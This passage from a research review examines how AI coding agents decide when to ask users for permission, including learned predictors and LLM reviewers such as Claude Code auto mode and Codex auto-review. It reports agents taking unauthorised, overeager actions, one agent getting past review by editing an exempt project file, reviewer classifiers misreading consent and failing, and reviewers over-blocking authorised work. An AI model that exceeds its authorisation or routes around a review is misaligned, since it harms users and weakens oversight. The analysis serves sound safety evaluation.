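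Agents' estimates of their own success are also poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the most accurate probabilities.

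An average can hide errors of this kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of their 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated because its average estimate of its own accuracy was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%. But its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

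Uncertainty is also harder to estimate over a long task. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's errors are correlated because each step builds on its earlier output, so one can infer little about the whole task from good calibration at each step. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 20 steps right has an 82% chance of getting them all right if its errors are independent, but that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 99% depending on how the errors are correlated.

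### Learning to defer

Abstention treats whoever receives the case as a black box. Learning to defer also takes account of how well that person is likely to do. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the usual objective, which they credit to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Training minimises the average of

(1 − d) × model's loss + d × expert's loss + c × d

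where d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of consulting the expert. The best rule is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. For a permission request, this is the cost rule again, but now the system learns from examples which requests satisfy it.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a small language model that can pass a task to a more capable one. At the last step, the small model should pass the task on if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's reliability, γ is the cost of passing the task on and L is the cost of an error. If q is 0.95 and γ is 1, the threshold is 75% when L is 5 and almost 95% when L is 5,000. It never exceeds 95%, however bad the error would be. A small model that accurately puts its chance of being right at 96% should therefore keep the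 task, because the larger model is right only 95% of the time.

The deferral objective is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments that reduce the loss, but this loss stays constant until a decision flips and then jumps. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They try to prove that it is consistent, meaning that a model that minimises the surrogate also minimises the true objective. Mozannar and Sontag's approach treats "defer" as an extra answer, so one network learns both to predict and to defer.

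In the two-stage version, the predictors already exist and stay fixed. Training adjusts only a router, which chooses who handles each case. This suits expensive language models, and Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, write its loss for a single case as

deferral loss = sum over experts k of cost of expert k on this case × (1 if the router chooses k, otherwise 0)

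Only the penalty for the chosen expert counts. This penalty is commonly 1 if the answer is wrong, plus a fixed amount for using the expert.

The developer has to supply these costs for training, one for each option in each example, including the option that nobody took. In the earlier case of two worlds with identical logs, a router would learn never to ask if it were given the costs of publishing untidy drafts, and always to ask if given the costs of publishing bank details.

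### When one expert handles almost everything

Even with the right costs, a router can learn to ignore an expert that is rarely the best choice. Cortes and colleagues call this expert imbalance and propose a remedy, MILD. The router gives each expert a score and chooses the one with the highest. During training, MILD requires a wider lead before it counts a choice of the dominant expert as secure, which keeps the router from choosing that expert for everything. In theory, the required lead should grow with the cube root of the number of cases assigned to that expert, so an expert with eight times as many cases needs twice the lead, other things being equal.

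The tests of MILD used multiple-choice questions in mathematics and history. The experts were three language models with 7 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and the router learned from 4,000 questions. One test counted only errors, while the other added penalties of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 for using the large, medium and small models. The table compares MILD with TDEF, the leading earlier method, and with the ideal choice for each question.

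| Costs | Router | Large model | Medium model | Small model | Deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | Ideal | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% | – |
| | TDEF | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.438 ± 0.080 |
| | MILD | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 0.425 ± 0.080 |
| Errors and fees | Ideal | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% | – |
| | TDEF | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.928 ± 0.030 |
| | MILD | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% | 0.813 ± 0.040 |

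TDEF sent nearly every question to one model in both tests, while MILD divided the questions in proportions much closer to the ideal. But when only errors counted, MILD's loss was barely lower than TDEF's, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. A router can match the ideal proportions and still send the wrong questions to each model. The improvement was clearer when fees counted too. MILD also had a lower loss than TDEF in all the main image-recognition tests.

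Cortes and colleagues then skewed the fees so that the large model was the best choice for 95% of questions. TDEF sent every question to the large model and had a loss of 0.950, while MILD sent 5.4% elsewhere and had a loss of 0.885. MILD's lower loss is encouraging for an agent that should ask only occasionally. But the exceptions made up 5% of questions, 50 times the share of harmful requests in the 10,000-request example, and every wrong answer carried the same penalty.

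They also added 20% random noise to the costs used in training. MILD's loss rose only from 0.813 to 0.826, while TDEF's rose from 0.928 to 1.054. But a permission agent's cost estimates could be wrong by far more than 20%, because its developer may not know whether a leaked file is as bad as 5 interruptions or 5,000.

Expert imbalance is an uneven split of cases among the possible decision-makers, whereas the class imbalance that makes dangerous requests hard to learn is an uneven split among the possible answers. In the multiple-choice test, the large model dominated because the questions were hard for the small ones, regardless of how the correct answers were distributed. A permission log could have balanced classes but very unbalanced experts if, for instance, the user refused half of all newsletters and the agent could predict every refusal. The experts can also be less unbalanced than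 the classes. Only 0.1% of the 10,000 requests were harmful, but the cost rule sent 10% of all requests to the user. Repeating the rare refusals in the training data addresses class imbalance, but it doesn't ensure that the router sends the right cases to the user.

### Three kinds of doubt

A model's confidence measures only how sure it is about what it predicts. An agent deciding whether to ask may be unsure how the user would answer, what the action will do, or how bad the result would be.

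| Doubt about | What could reduce it | In Robb's sale |
|---|---|---|
| What the user would say | The user's past answers | Would he approve this message? |
| What the action will do | Records of outcomes, or a check before acting | Will the buyer come to the house tonight? |
| How bad that would be | A judgement by the people affected | How much does it matter if Robb isn't expecting him? |

When a model learns to imitate a user's permission choices, its confidence measures only how predictable the user's answer is. After Robb tapped "Allow Always", Muse could predict with high confidence that he would approve the next message, but that confidence was no evidence about where the buyer would go.

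Most tests of abstention also cover only one of these doubts. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, a model's answer on a loan application was correct if it matched the lender's decision. A model could be 99% sure of that decision, and correct, without any idea whether the borrower would repay. The experiments also counted every mistake equally. The Guardian in CORA estimates whether an action will be harmful, which is closer to what a user needs, but its yes-or-no labels don't record how severe the harm would be. Bai and Jin account for severity but assume that the developer already has a formula for it.

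The cost rule uses the probability and severity of harm, and a developer who is unsure about the severity should use its average. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of exposing a file. There is a 90% chance that the file is trivial, in which case exposing it would be as bad as 10 interruptions, and a 10% chance that it contains bank details, in which case exposing it would be as bad as 10,000. An agent that assumes the most likely severity calculates an expected loss of 0.1 interruptions and goes ahead. The average severity is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009, so the expected loss is actually about 10 interruptions, and asking a reliable user is well worth one.

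What the agent should do also depends on what it is unsure about. It should ask when it doesn't know what the user wants. But when it doesn't know what an action will do, the user may not know either. With the script whose contents can't be guessed from its name, the agent would do better to read the script or try it on a copy. In the example of the exposed file, it could look for bank details in the file before deciding whether it needs to ask.

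## Permission predictors trained on users' decisions

An agent can learn from a user's past answers to predict how the user would answer a new request, even if those answers show little about what an action will do or how bad the result would be. Such predictions are useful because agents make far more requests than anyone can consider properly. In practice, a predictor usually replaces a crude setting such as "Allow Always", or a user who has stopped reading the requests, rather than a user who weighs each one. Users also want different things, so a single rule written by a company will be wrong for many of them.

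### Predictors on phones

Phone makers faced this problem before AI agents did. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for about a month in early 2016. Apps on each phone requested sensitive data, such as the owner's location or text messages, about once every six seconds. Newer versions of Android dealt with this by asking the user the first time an app requested a given type of data, then applying that answer to every later request by that app for the same type.

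About once a day, the researchers' software picked a request an app had just made and asked the owner whether she would have allowed it. Her answer had no effect on the app. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of these requests, and asking on first use would have matched their answers about 85% of the time.

The researchers then trained a predictor on other people's answers and up to 12 of the user's own. Its features included whether the app was visible on the screen and how often the user had refused similar requests. After 12 questions, about as many as Android would have asked, the predictor matched 96.8% of the user's remaining answers. It made about a fifth as many mistakes as Android's method of asking on first use.

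This is a strong result for everyday requests, but at one request every six seconds, a 3.2% error rate would still mean about 460 wrong decisions a day. In an earlier version of the predictor, the errors were split almost evenly between releasing data the user wanted to protect and blocking data she was happy to share. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that wrongly releasing data is probably worse, because "disclosed data cannot be taken back". They still tuned the predictor for accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally.

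They also sampled frequent requests more often than rare ones, because frequent requests tire users the most. This suited their purpose, but it left only about 33 questions on call logs and 23 on browsing history, out of 4,224.

An earlier phone predictor has been criticised because its developers deleted "conflicting" decisions, where a user refused an app a permission and later allowed it. Such conflicts arise nearly half the time in real use, so deleting them makes people look more predictable than they are.

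### A predictor for AI agents

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a similar predictor for AI agents. It draws on a study in which 205 people imagined they were training a personal assistant that needed their data for tasks such as booking a flight or filing taxes. For each piece of data, participants chose "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" or "never share".

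The predictor combines two methods. The first gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, along with facts such as her age group and how much she values privacy, and has it predict her next decision. The second is collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to recommend products. It finds people who have made similar decisions and predicts that they will continue to agree. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions as extra examples.

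The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, and it predicted 85.1% correctly. When it decided only the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would have to answer the rest. Without any of the user's own earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69.3% from always predicting "share". Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

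The best argument for learning from each user's decisions is how much people disagreed. For account credentials, Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.498, where 0.5 would mean an even split. This corresponds to a split of roughly 55% to 45%, so even the more popular rule would go against the wishes of about 45% of people. For passport documents, it would go against the wishes of about 38%. A system therefore has to find out what each user wants, and the user's earlier answers are an obvious source.

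But this disagreement also makes prediction harder. Other people's answers help least when people are evenly split, and accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data:

| Kind of data | Accuracy | Grants wrongly predicted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 100% | 0% |
| Driver's licence number | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Personal identification numbers | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| Payment method details | 59.1% | 87.5% |

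Most of these errors were overly cautious. When a participant was willing to share payment details, the predictor usually predicted a refusal. This is evidence against the claim that imitation fails on costly cases. Users are often careful with obviously sensitive data, and a predictor can learn that from their answers. If the agent asked the user whenever it predicted a refusal, most of these errors would lead to needless questions instead of failed bookings.

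However, refusals made up 31% of the decisions in this study, whereas users refuse only 3% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The study therefore shows that a predictor can learn caution from many refusals, but it doesn't test whether a few would be enough.

Across all kinds of data, the predictor wrongly expected the user to share in 15.2% of the cases where she had refused, or about 350 decisions. The accuracy score treats these errors alike, whether the data was a favourite film or a passport number. At 94.4% accuracy, the predictor makes one mistake in about 18 decisions. If each question interrupts the user once and she always answers correctly, letting the predictor decide is better than asking only if the average mistake is less bad than about 18 interruptions. If the predictor decides everything, it makes mistakes more often and the limit drops to about seven. Wrongly sharing a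 film preference would fall within both limits, but wrongly sharing a passport number would exceed them.

### The answers that the test left out

Wu and colleagues reasonably kept only the "always" and "never" answers, since these give the assistant a standing instruction. But when a task needed the data, participants gave these answers only about 45% of the time and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again.

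Those answers are the most informative in the study for a policy on when to ask. A predictor trained without them can learn whether a user would share her passport, but not whether she wants to be consulted each time. For requests to fetch files for a trip from participants' cloud storage, often passport scans or visas, 56% of answers were "share but ask me next time" and only 18% were "always share". The researchers also excluded people who had given standing answers in fewer than five tasks, which probably removed some of those who most wanted to be asked.

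Some of the remaining answers were unwise. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The test counts a prediction as correct if it matches the participant's answer, so a predictor that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

Wu and colleagues suggest refining the predictor by setting stricter confidence thresholds for some users or subjects and by leaving decisions about the most disputed kinds of data to the user. Both changes would help, but a developer would have to decide which data needs extra care.

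### Predicting when a user will step in

Users also reveal their preferences by interrupting an agent. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent across 400 tasks. Users could pause the agent, take over or hand control back. The researchers trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene.

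Their best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps. A program that never predicted an intervention would have scored the same, because users had intervened on only about 15% of steps. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of interventions that a model predicts with the share of its predicted interventions that actually happen. The model scored 0.302 out of 1, only slightly better than the 0.257 scored by a program that predicts an intervention at every step.

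Even so, users liked an agent with a smaller model of this kind built in, which asked only when the model predicted that they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original agent. This is encouraging, although only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the questionnaire measured satisfaction, not harm. People may well prefer an agent that interrupts at roughly the right moments, but their ratings don't show whether it would interrupt before a serious mistake.

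The intervention records also share a weakness with approval logs, because a user who doesn't intervene may be satisfied or may not be watching. Guo and colleagues left users who never intervened out of training and testing.

### A coding agent that learns after each answer

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that updates its policy on when to ask permission as the developer uses it. Hedwig first checks each proposed action against hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". The developer writes these constraints in ordinary language and confirms Hedwig's interpretation of them. Software outside the language model then enforces them.

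If no constraint settles the matter, Hedwig scores the action with a logistic regression on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely next time. After five approvals for a utility file, Hedwig is less likely to ask about that file, and after three refusals for a more sensitive file, it is more likely to ask about that one. A developer can also revoke a single learned preference without erasing the rest.

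The constraints protect against known dangers no matter how many approvals the developer gives, and the starting weights reflect the designers' judgement of risk. But the system still learns by imitating the developer, so a feature such as security gains weight only if it helps predict the developer's answers.

The thresholds are also permissive. In a demonstration, Hedwig silently took actions that scored above 0.90, took but flagged those between 0.20 and 0.90, and asked permission only below 0.20. If the score is the probability of approval, Hedwig asks only when the estimated chance of refusal is above 80%. Under the cost rule with a reliable reviewer, that threshold is right only if a mistake is 1.25 times as bad as an interruption. This may be reasonable for code that a developer can easily restore, but Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a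 change is reversible.

The test of Hedwig used two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. The two developers were invented, one cautious and one permissive, and Hedwig was trained on 20 made-up decisions for each. Another language model judged which changes Hedwig should ask about, and chose four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, given written instructions to be cautious, asked about only two of the four but no needless questions. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four needless questions and Claude Code asked none. The researchers call this evaluation illustrative, and the sample is so small that catching four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. All the changes were routine, so the test doesn't cover costly cases.

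The weight on risky types of change also seems to have moved in the wrong direction. It moved towards approval after training on the cautious developer's refusals of such changes, and towards asking for the permissive developer. The researchers present this difference as evidence of personalisation without explaining its direction. The cause may be how they coded the feature, or that they measured these shifts after only 15 decisions. By the rule of thumb of ten examples per feature, 13 features would require 130 refusals.

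During preparation for the test, Hedwig also treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the user wanted fewer questions, and relaxed its checks on low-risk plans. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold without having expressed that preference. A careful user with a reliable agent and someone who never reads the prompts would both pass it, and Hedwig would treat them the same way except on plans that involve security, where it keeps its checks.

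### When silence stops the learning

A learned asking policy also determines which answers it will receive in future. Suppose a developer approves five changes to a file and the agent then stops asking about that file. Five approvals in a row are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a refusal rate as high as 45%. If the developer would refuse one change in 200, the next 1,000 changes will include about five that she would have refused, but the log won't contain those refusals because the agent no longer asks.

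This creates a feedback loop in which users' answers can teach an agent to ask less, but an agent that asks too seldom doesn't get the answers that would teach it to ask more. The loop gets worse if the developer records users' silence as approval, because the model then grows more confident by learning from its own decisions.

The phone study shows how quickly this could happen. After 12 questions, the predictor was confident about every tested decision for 121 of the 131 users. If it asked only when unsure, it would have stopped asking those users about such requests. Its median error rate for them was 2%, but it would have kept making those errors because no further questions would have corrected them. It would also have been slow to detect when a user changed her mind.

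Users can break the loop by reviewing what the agent did. Wijesekera and colleagues propose a panel for correcting the predictor's decisions, and after each session Hedwig lists the actions it approved without asking. Hedwig also records failed software tests, which are evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's approval. But a developer who ignores the summary hasn't approved its contents. Of the 21 other systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

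Another remedy is for the agent to keep asking about a small random share of the actions it would otherwise take silently. If it asks about 1% of them, each answer can represent 100 similar actions in training. This correction is impossible for actions the agent has no chance of asking about.

For a user with 20 requests a day, this would add only about one question every five days, and it would keep the model up to date on common requests. But if one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a random question would fall on a dangerous request only once every 137 years on average. Random questions therefore don't protect a single user against rare harms, though a company could find such cases sooner across many users.

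### Fresh labels from an expert

The feedback loop resembles the way an imitator's errors compound over a long task. In both, the model's decisions determine what happens next, so the old log no longer represents what the agent will face. But compounding errors take the agent into unfamiliar situations, while the feedback loop can leave it in a familiar situation where it has stopped asking the user and so gets no new answers.

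In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy for compounding error. The imitator acts, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the original examples, retrains the imitator and repeats. This teaches the imitator to recover from its own mistakes. If it can recover from each mistake with little loss, its total loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

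For a permission agent, the expert is the user, so DAgger would need her answers even for actions the agent would have taken alone. Asking her before every action would remove the benefit of automation. Having her label a sample at the end of the day would interrupt her less. That works for a badly filed email, but if a message has already given out her address, her label would come too late to prevent the harm, although it could prevent a similar mistake later.

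Like any approvals, these labels would help only if she read each action before answering.

### No direct comparison on costly cases

No controlled experiment appears to have compared a policy for asking permission that imitates users' choices with one that weighs costs on costly cases. The Electric Elves team replaced the first kind with the second but never ran both on the same meetings.

The nearest test concerns a different decision, which is when an assistant should offer help that nobody has requested. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, have a model estimate the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept it. The assistant offers help if the chance of acceptance is at least

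threshold = F ÷ (F + need × M)

where F is the cost of an unwanted offer and M is the cost of missing a chance to help. If M is three times F, the threshold is 27% when the model is 90% sure that the user needs help, and 77% when it is only 10% sure.

With an untrained model's probabilities, this rule had an F1 score of 70.3%, lower than the 80.7% for a fixed threshold of 50%. A simpler cost-based threshold that ignored need scored 46.8%. Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results to inaccurate probabilities. Their trained and calibrated system reached 86.6%.

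This is a fair warning that weighing mistakes by their harm doesn't help if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. But F1 doesn't measure the harm that the rule was designed to reduce, so the test can't show which threshold did less of it. The mistakes were also mild, at worst an unwanted offer or a missed chance to help.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a policy that schedules confirmations during a long task by estimating how much time users would spend finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. Compared with asking for confirmation only at the end, the policy cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. However, the study didn't compare it with a learned policy, and it considered only time, as the telephone system did.

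Researchers could compare the two policies directly by training both on the same log, then adding harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. Independent judges would decide in advance how harmful each mistake would be, and the researchers would compare the total harm and the number of interruptions. They would also need to test the policy that imitates users with a threshold below the usual 50%, to tell whether it failed because of what it had learned or only because of the threshold.

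### Where learned policies work well

The evidence for learned policies is strongest for frequent decisions. A user supplies enough examples to train a predictor within days, and occasional questions will soon reveal any change in her preferences. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right 92% of the time about sharing data with a calendar, a type of sharing for which participants were often willing to grant standing permission.

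The decisions should also be low-stakes and reversible. A mistake is then little more trouble for the user than a question would have been, and the user can correct it afterwards, which gives the model the answer it would have got by asking. Hedwig's permissive thresholds make sense for a change that a developer can undo in seconds, but not for deleting the only copy of a file.

Learning from past choices helps most when the decision depends on personal preference. Engineers can write a rule against publishing passwords without studying anyone's habits, but they can't write one for which meetings a particular person likes to move. Some personal choices, such as whether to share employment details, can also do serious harm if the agent gets them wrong. The agent should still ask in those cases, but it could use the model's prediction to word the question or suggest an answer.

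In Robb's case, Muse could have learned which opening offers he usually rejects and how soon he likes to reply. If Muse wrongly rejected an offer for the keyboard, he could write to the buyer again.

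## Approval by a model that follows written rules

Learned predictors suit frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm. For dangerous actions, several developers of coding agents now use a separate model that checks each proposed action against written criteria. A rule against destroying databases applies from the first day, even if no user has refused such an action before. But the rule only helps if someone thinks to write it and the model applies it correctly.

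### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented reviewer of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. An action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. It suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
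2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can check them later with version control, which keeps a history of every file.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a model called the classifier. On a fast first pass, the classifier answers only whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first pass says to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
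5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the output of those commands. It also removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

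The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists. Under other rules, users authorise what they ask for, and anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, asking the agent to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) doesn't authorise it to delete a whole batch of them.

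Many of these rules apply specifically to actions that are hard to undo or that affect things outside the user's own project. Both traits suggest a large L in the cost rule, although none of the rules gives a number for the harm.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the employee had not authorised.

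| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% means the classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 30%. That is enough to conclude that the classifier catches most such actions, but not to tell whether a new rule has cut the miss rate from 17% to 12%.

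The 52 actions may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first pass on these cases, so the 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly found that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

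The classifier and a model that imitates the user's past choices can both treat approval of one action as approval of a riskier one. After fifty approved messages, for example, the imitator may wrongly predict that the user would also approve one containing his address. The classifier's mistake should be easier to fix, because the classifier has already identified the danger and only needs a stricter test of consent. In March, however, Anthropic had found no wording that fixed the problem without making the classifier worse overall.

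Under Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. Saying "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

### Limits that nobody stated

Consent is hard to judge because the same action can be allowed or forbidden depending on facts outside it. In an example from *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an agent may issue a refund while it has delegated authority, but not after someone revokes that authority.

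*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches. Items that the agent must leave alone sit next to the ones it may touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes that the agent attempted, or 81%.

Part of the problem was that edits inside the project folder were exempt from review. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the project file that listed them, and the classifier never reviewed the edit. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier let through 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

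*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same 128 requests. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions (13 of 24), the one in Qwen Code approved 80% (28 of 35), and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% (78 of 84). None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

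Two attempts to reduce misses failed. Switching to a stronger model from the same company slightly increased them for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer on the second pass, and Claude Code blocks the action when it gets no answer. Showing the reviewers the output of earlier commands didn't reduce misses overall either.

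Yang and colleagues found that the requests were the reason, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files connected with a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about this limit.

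The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to one component. They put the same recorded actions to the reviewers again, with and without that sentence:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
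|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter or looser threshold can't achieve. Extra information also became useful once the rules were explicit. When the researchers ran one procedure with nine models, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the output of earlier commands cut them to 2%. A command to cancel a numbered job doesn't show whose job it is, but an earlier list of jobs may.

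Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

These are best-case results, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key. Real users will forget some limits and state others wrongly. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents ask when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how many questions this would add. By contrast, Anthropic says auto mode currently encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or other instructions call for them.

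### Obvious dangers and invisible ones

Auto mode caught 89% of the flagrantly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its study of testers, so a miss rate above 50% may seem to contradict that result. The tests differ in where a reviewer could find evidence that the action was wrong:

| Evidence that the action was wrong | Actions tested | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain from the command | 1,053 | 11% |
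| In the command and the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Usually absent from everything the classifier could read | 24 | 42–67% |
| In the request, once someone had stated the scope | 24 | 8% |

A command to erase a whole disk looks dangerous whatever the user asked for. Deleting one old file is routine unless the file belongs to a colleague, but the command looks routine either way.

The first three rows come from different versions of auto mode and different tasks, so the gaps between them are only suggestive. The last two rows cover the same 24 actions, and the missing information clearly caused the difference between them. The third row gives a range because those actions were judged in three rounds, and the classifier's decisions also varied between rounds.

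None of these figures is a general miss rate. Ji and colleagues stress that their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and that their 81% doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%. Reviewers can also be too strict. In *DelegationBench* (2026), Serdar and Mertayak found that models shown an action to judge held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

### Who writes the rules

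Anthropic writes auto mode's default rules and can change them. In March, the rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Now Anthropic allows this by default, subject to checks on what the push contains. A user who relied on the old rule would have to notice the change and add her own rule.

Organisations can specify which storage, code repositories and web domains the classifier should trust. Users can also forbid an action outright, and Claude Code checks these prohibitions before the classifier runs, much as Hedwig does with its hard constraints. Saying "don't push" in conversation gives weaker protection, because the classifier has to find the statement in the transcript each time, and the statement can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

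OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works similarly. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox and sends the reviewer only those that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user only three times. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour.

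According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the default policy is public. A company can replace part of it, and an individual can write a local policy, but the company's version takes precedence. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the approval but may refuse again.

The wording of a rule affects how well a model applies it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this on artificial tool calls for a commercial reviewer that Beno builds. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, one of the leading models caught 89.3% of violations but would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised the catch rate to 98.2% and lowered the interruption rate to 4.8%.

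Vague rules cause so many interruptions because every action has to pass every rule. If each of 23 rules wrongly applies to 2% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, 37% of harmless actions will trigger at least one rule. Good wording therefore matters more as the list grows. But Beno measured only how well models followed the rules they had, which can't show whether the list is missing a rule.

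The rules missing from the requests in Yang and colleagues' test are of that kind. For example, Anthropic can't know which files belong to Alex. The user or the employer knows, but as Maes and Kozierok argued in the 1990s, most people won't write rules for their software and keep them up to date.

Some users do write broad rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at Garner Health who set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. At Nuro, engineers forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it. Rules like these are worth the effort of writing because they stay the same from one task to the next. But the files to delete change with each request, so the user has to specify them each time.

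### Judging consequences without a cost

Under a written rule about irreversible actions, a model has to judge whether an action can be undone, rather than how bad it would be, and it can do this from the action and its context. Users don't have to supply L, but someone still has to weigh harms against interruptions, and does so without stating a number.

Auto mode's second pass is an example. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the rates from March, the second pass prevents about 809 false blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. The second pass is therefore worth having only if a harm is less bad than about 780 false blocks. If each harm is as bad as 5,000 interruptions and a false block is as bad as one, the loss is about 4,150 with the first pass alone and about 8,540 with both.

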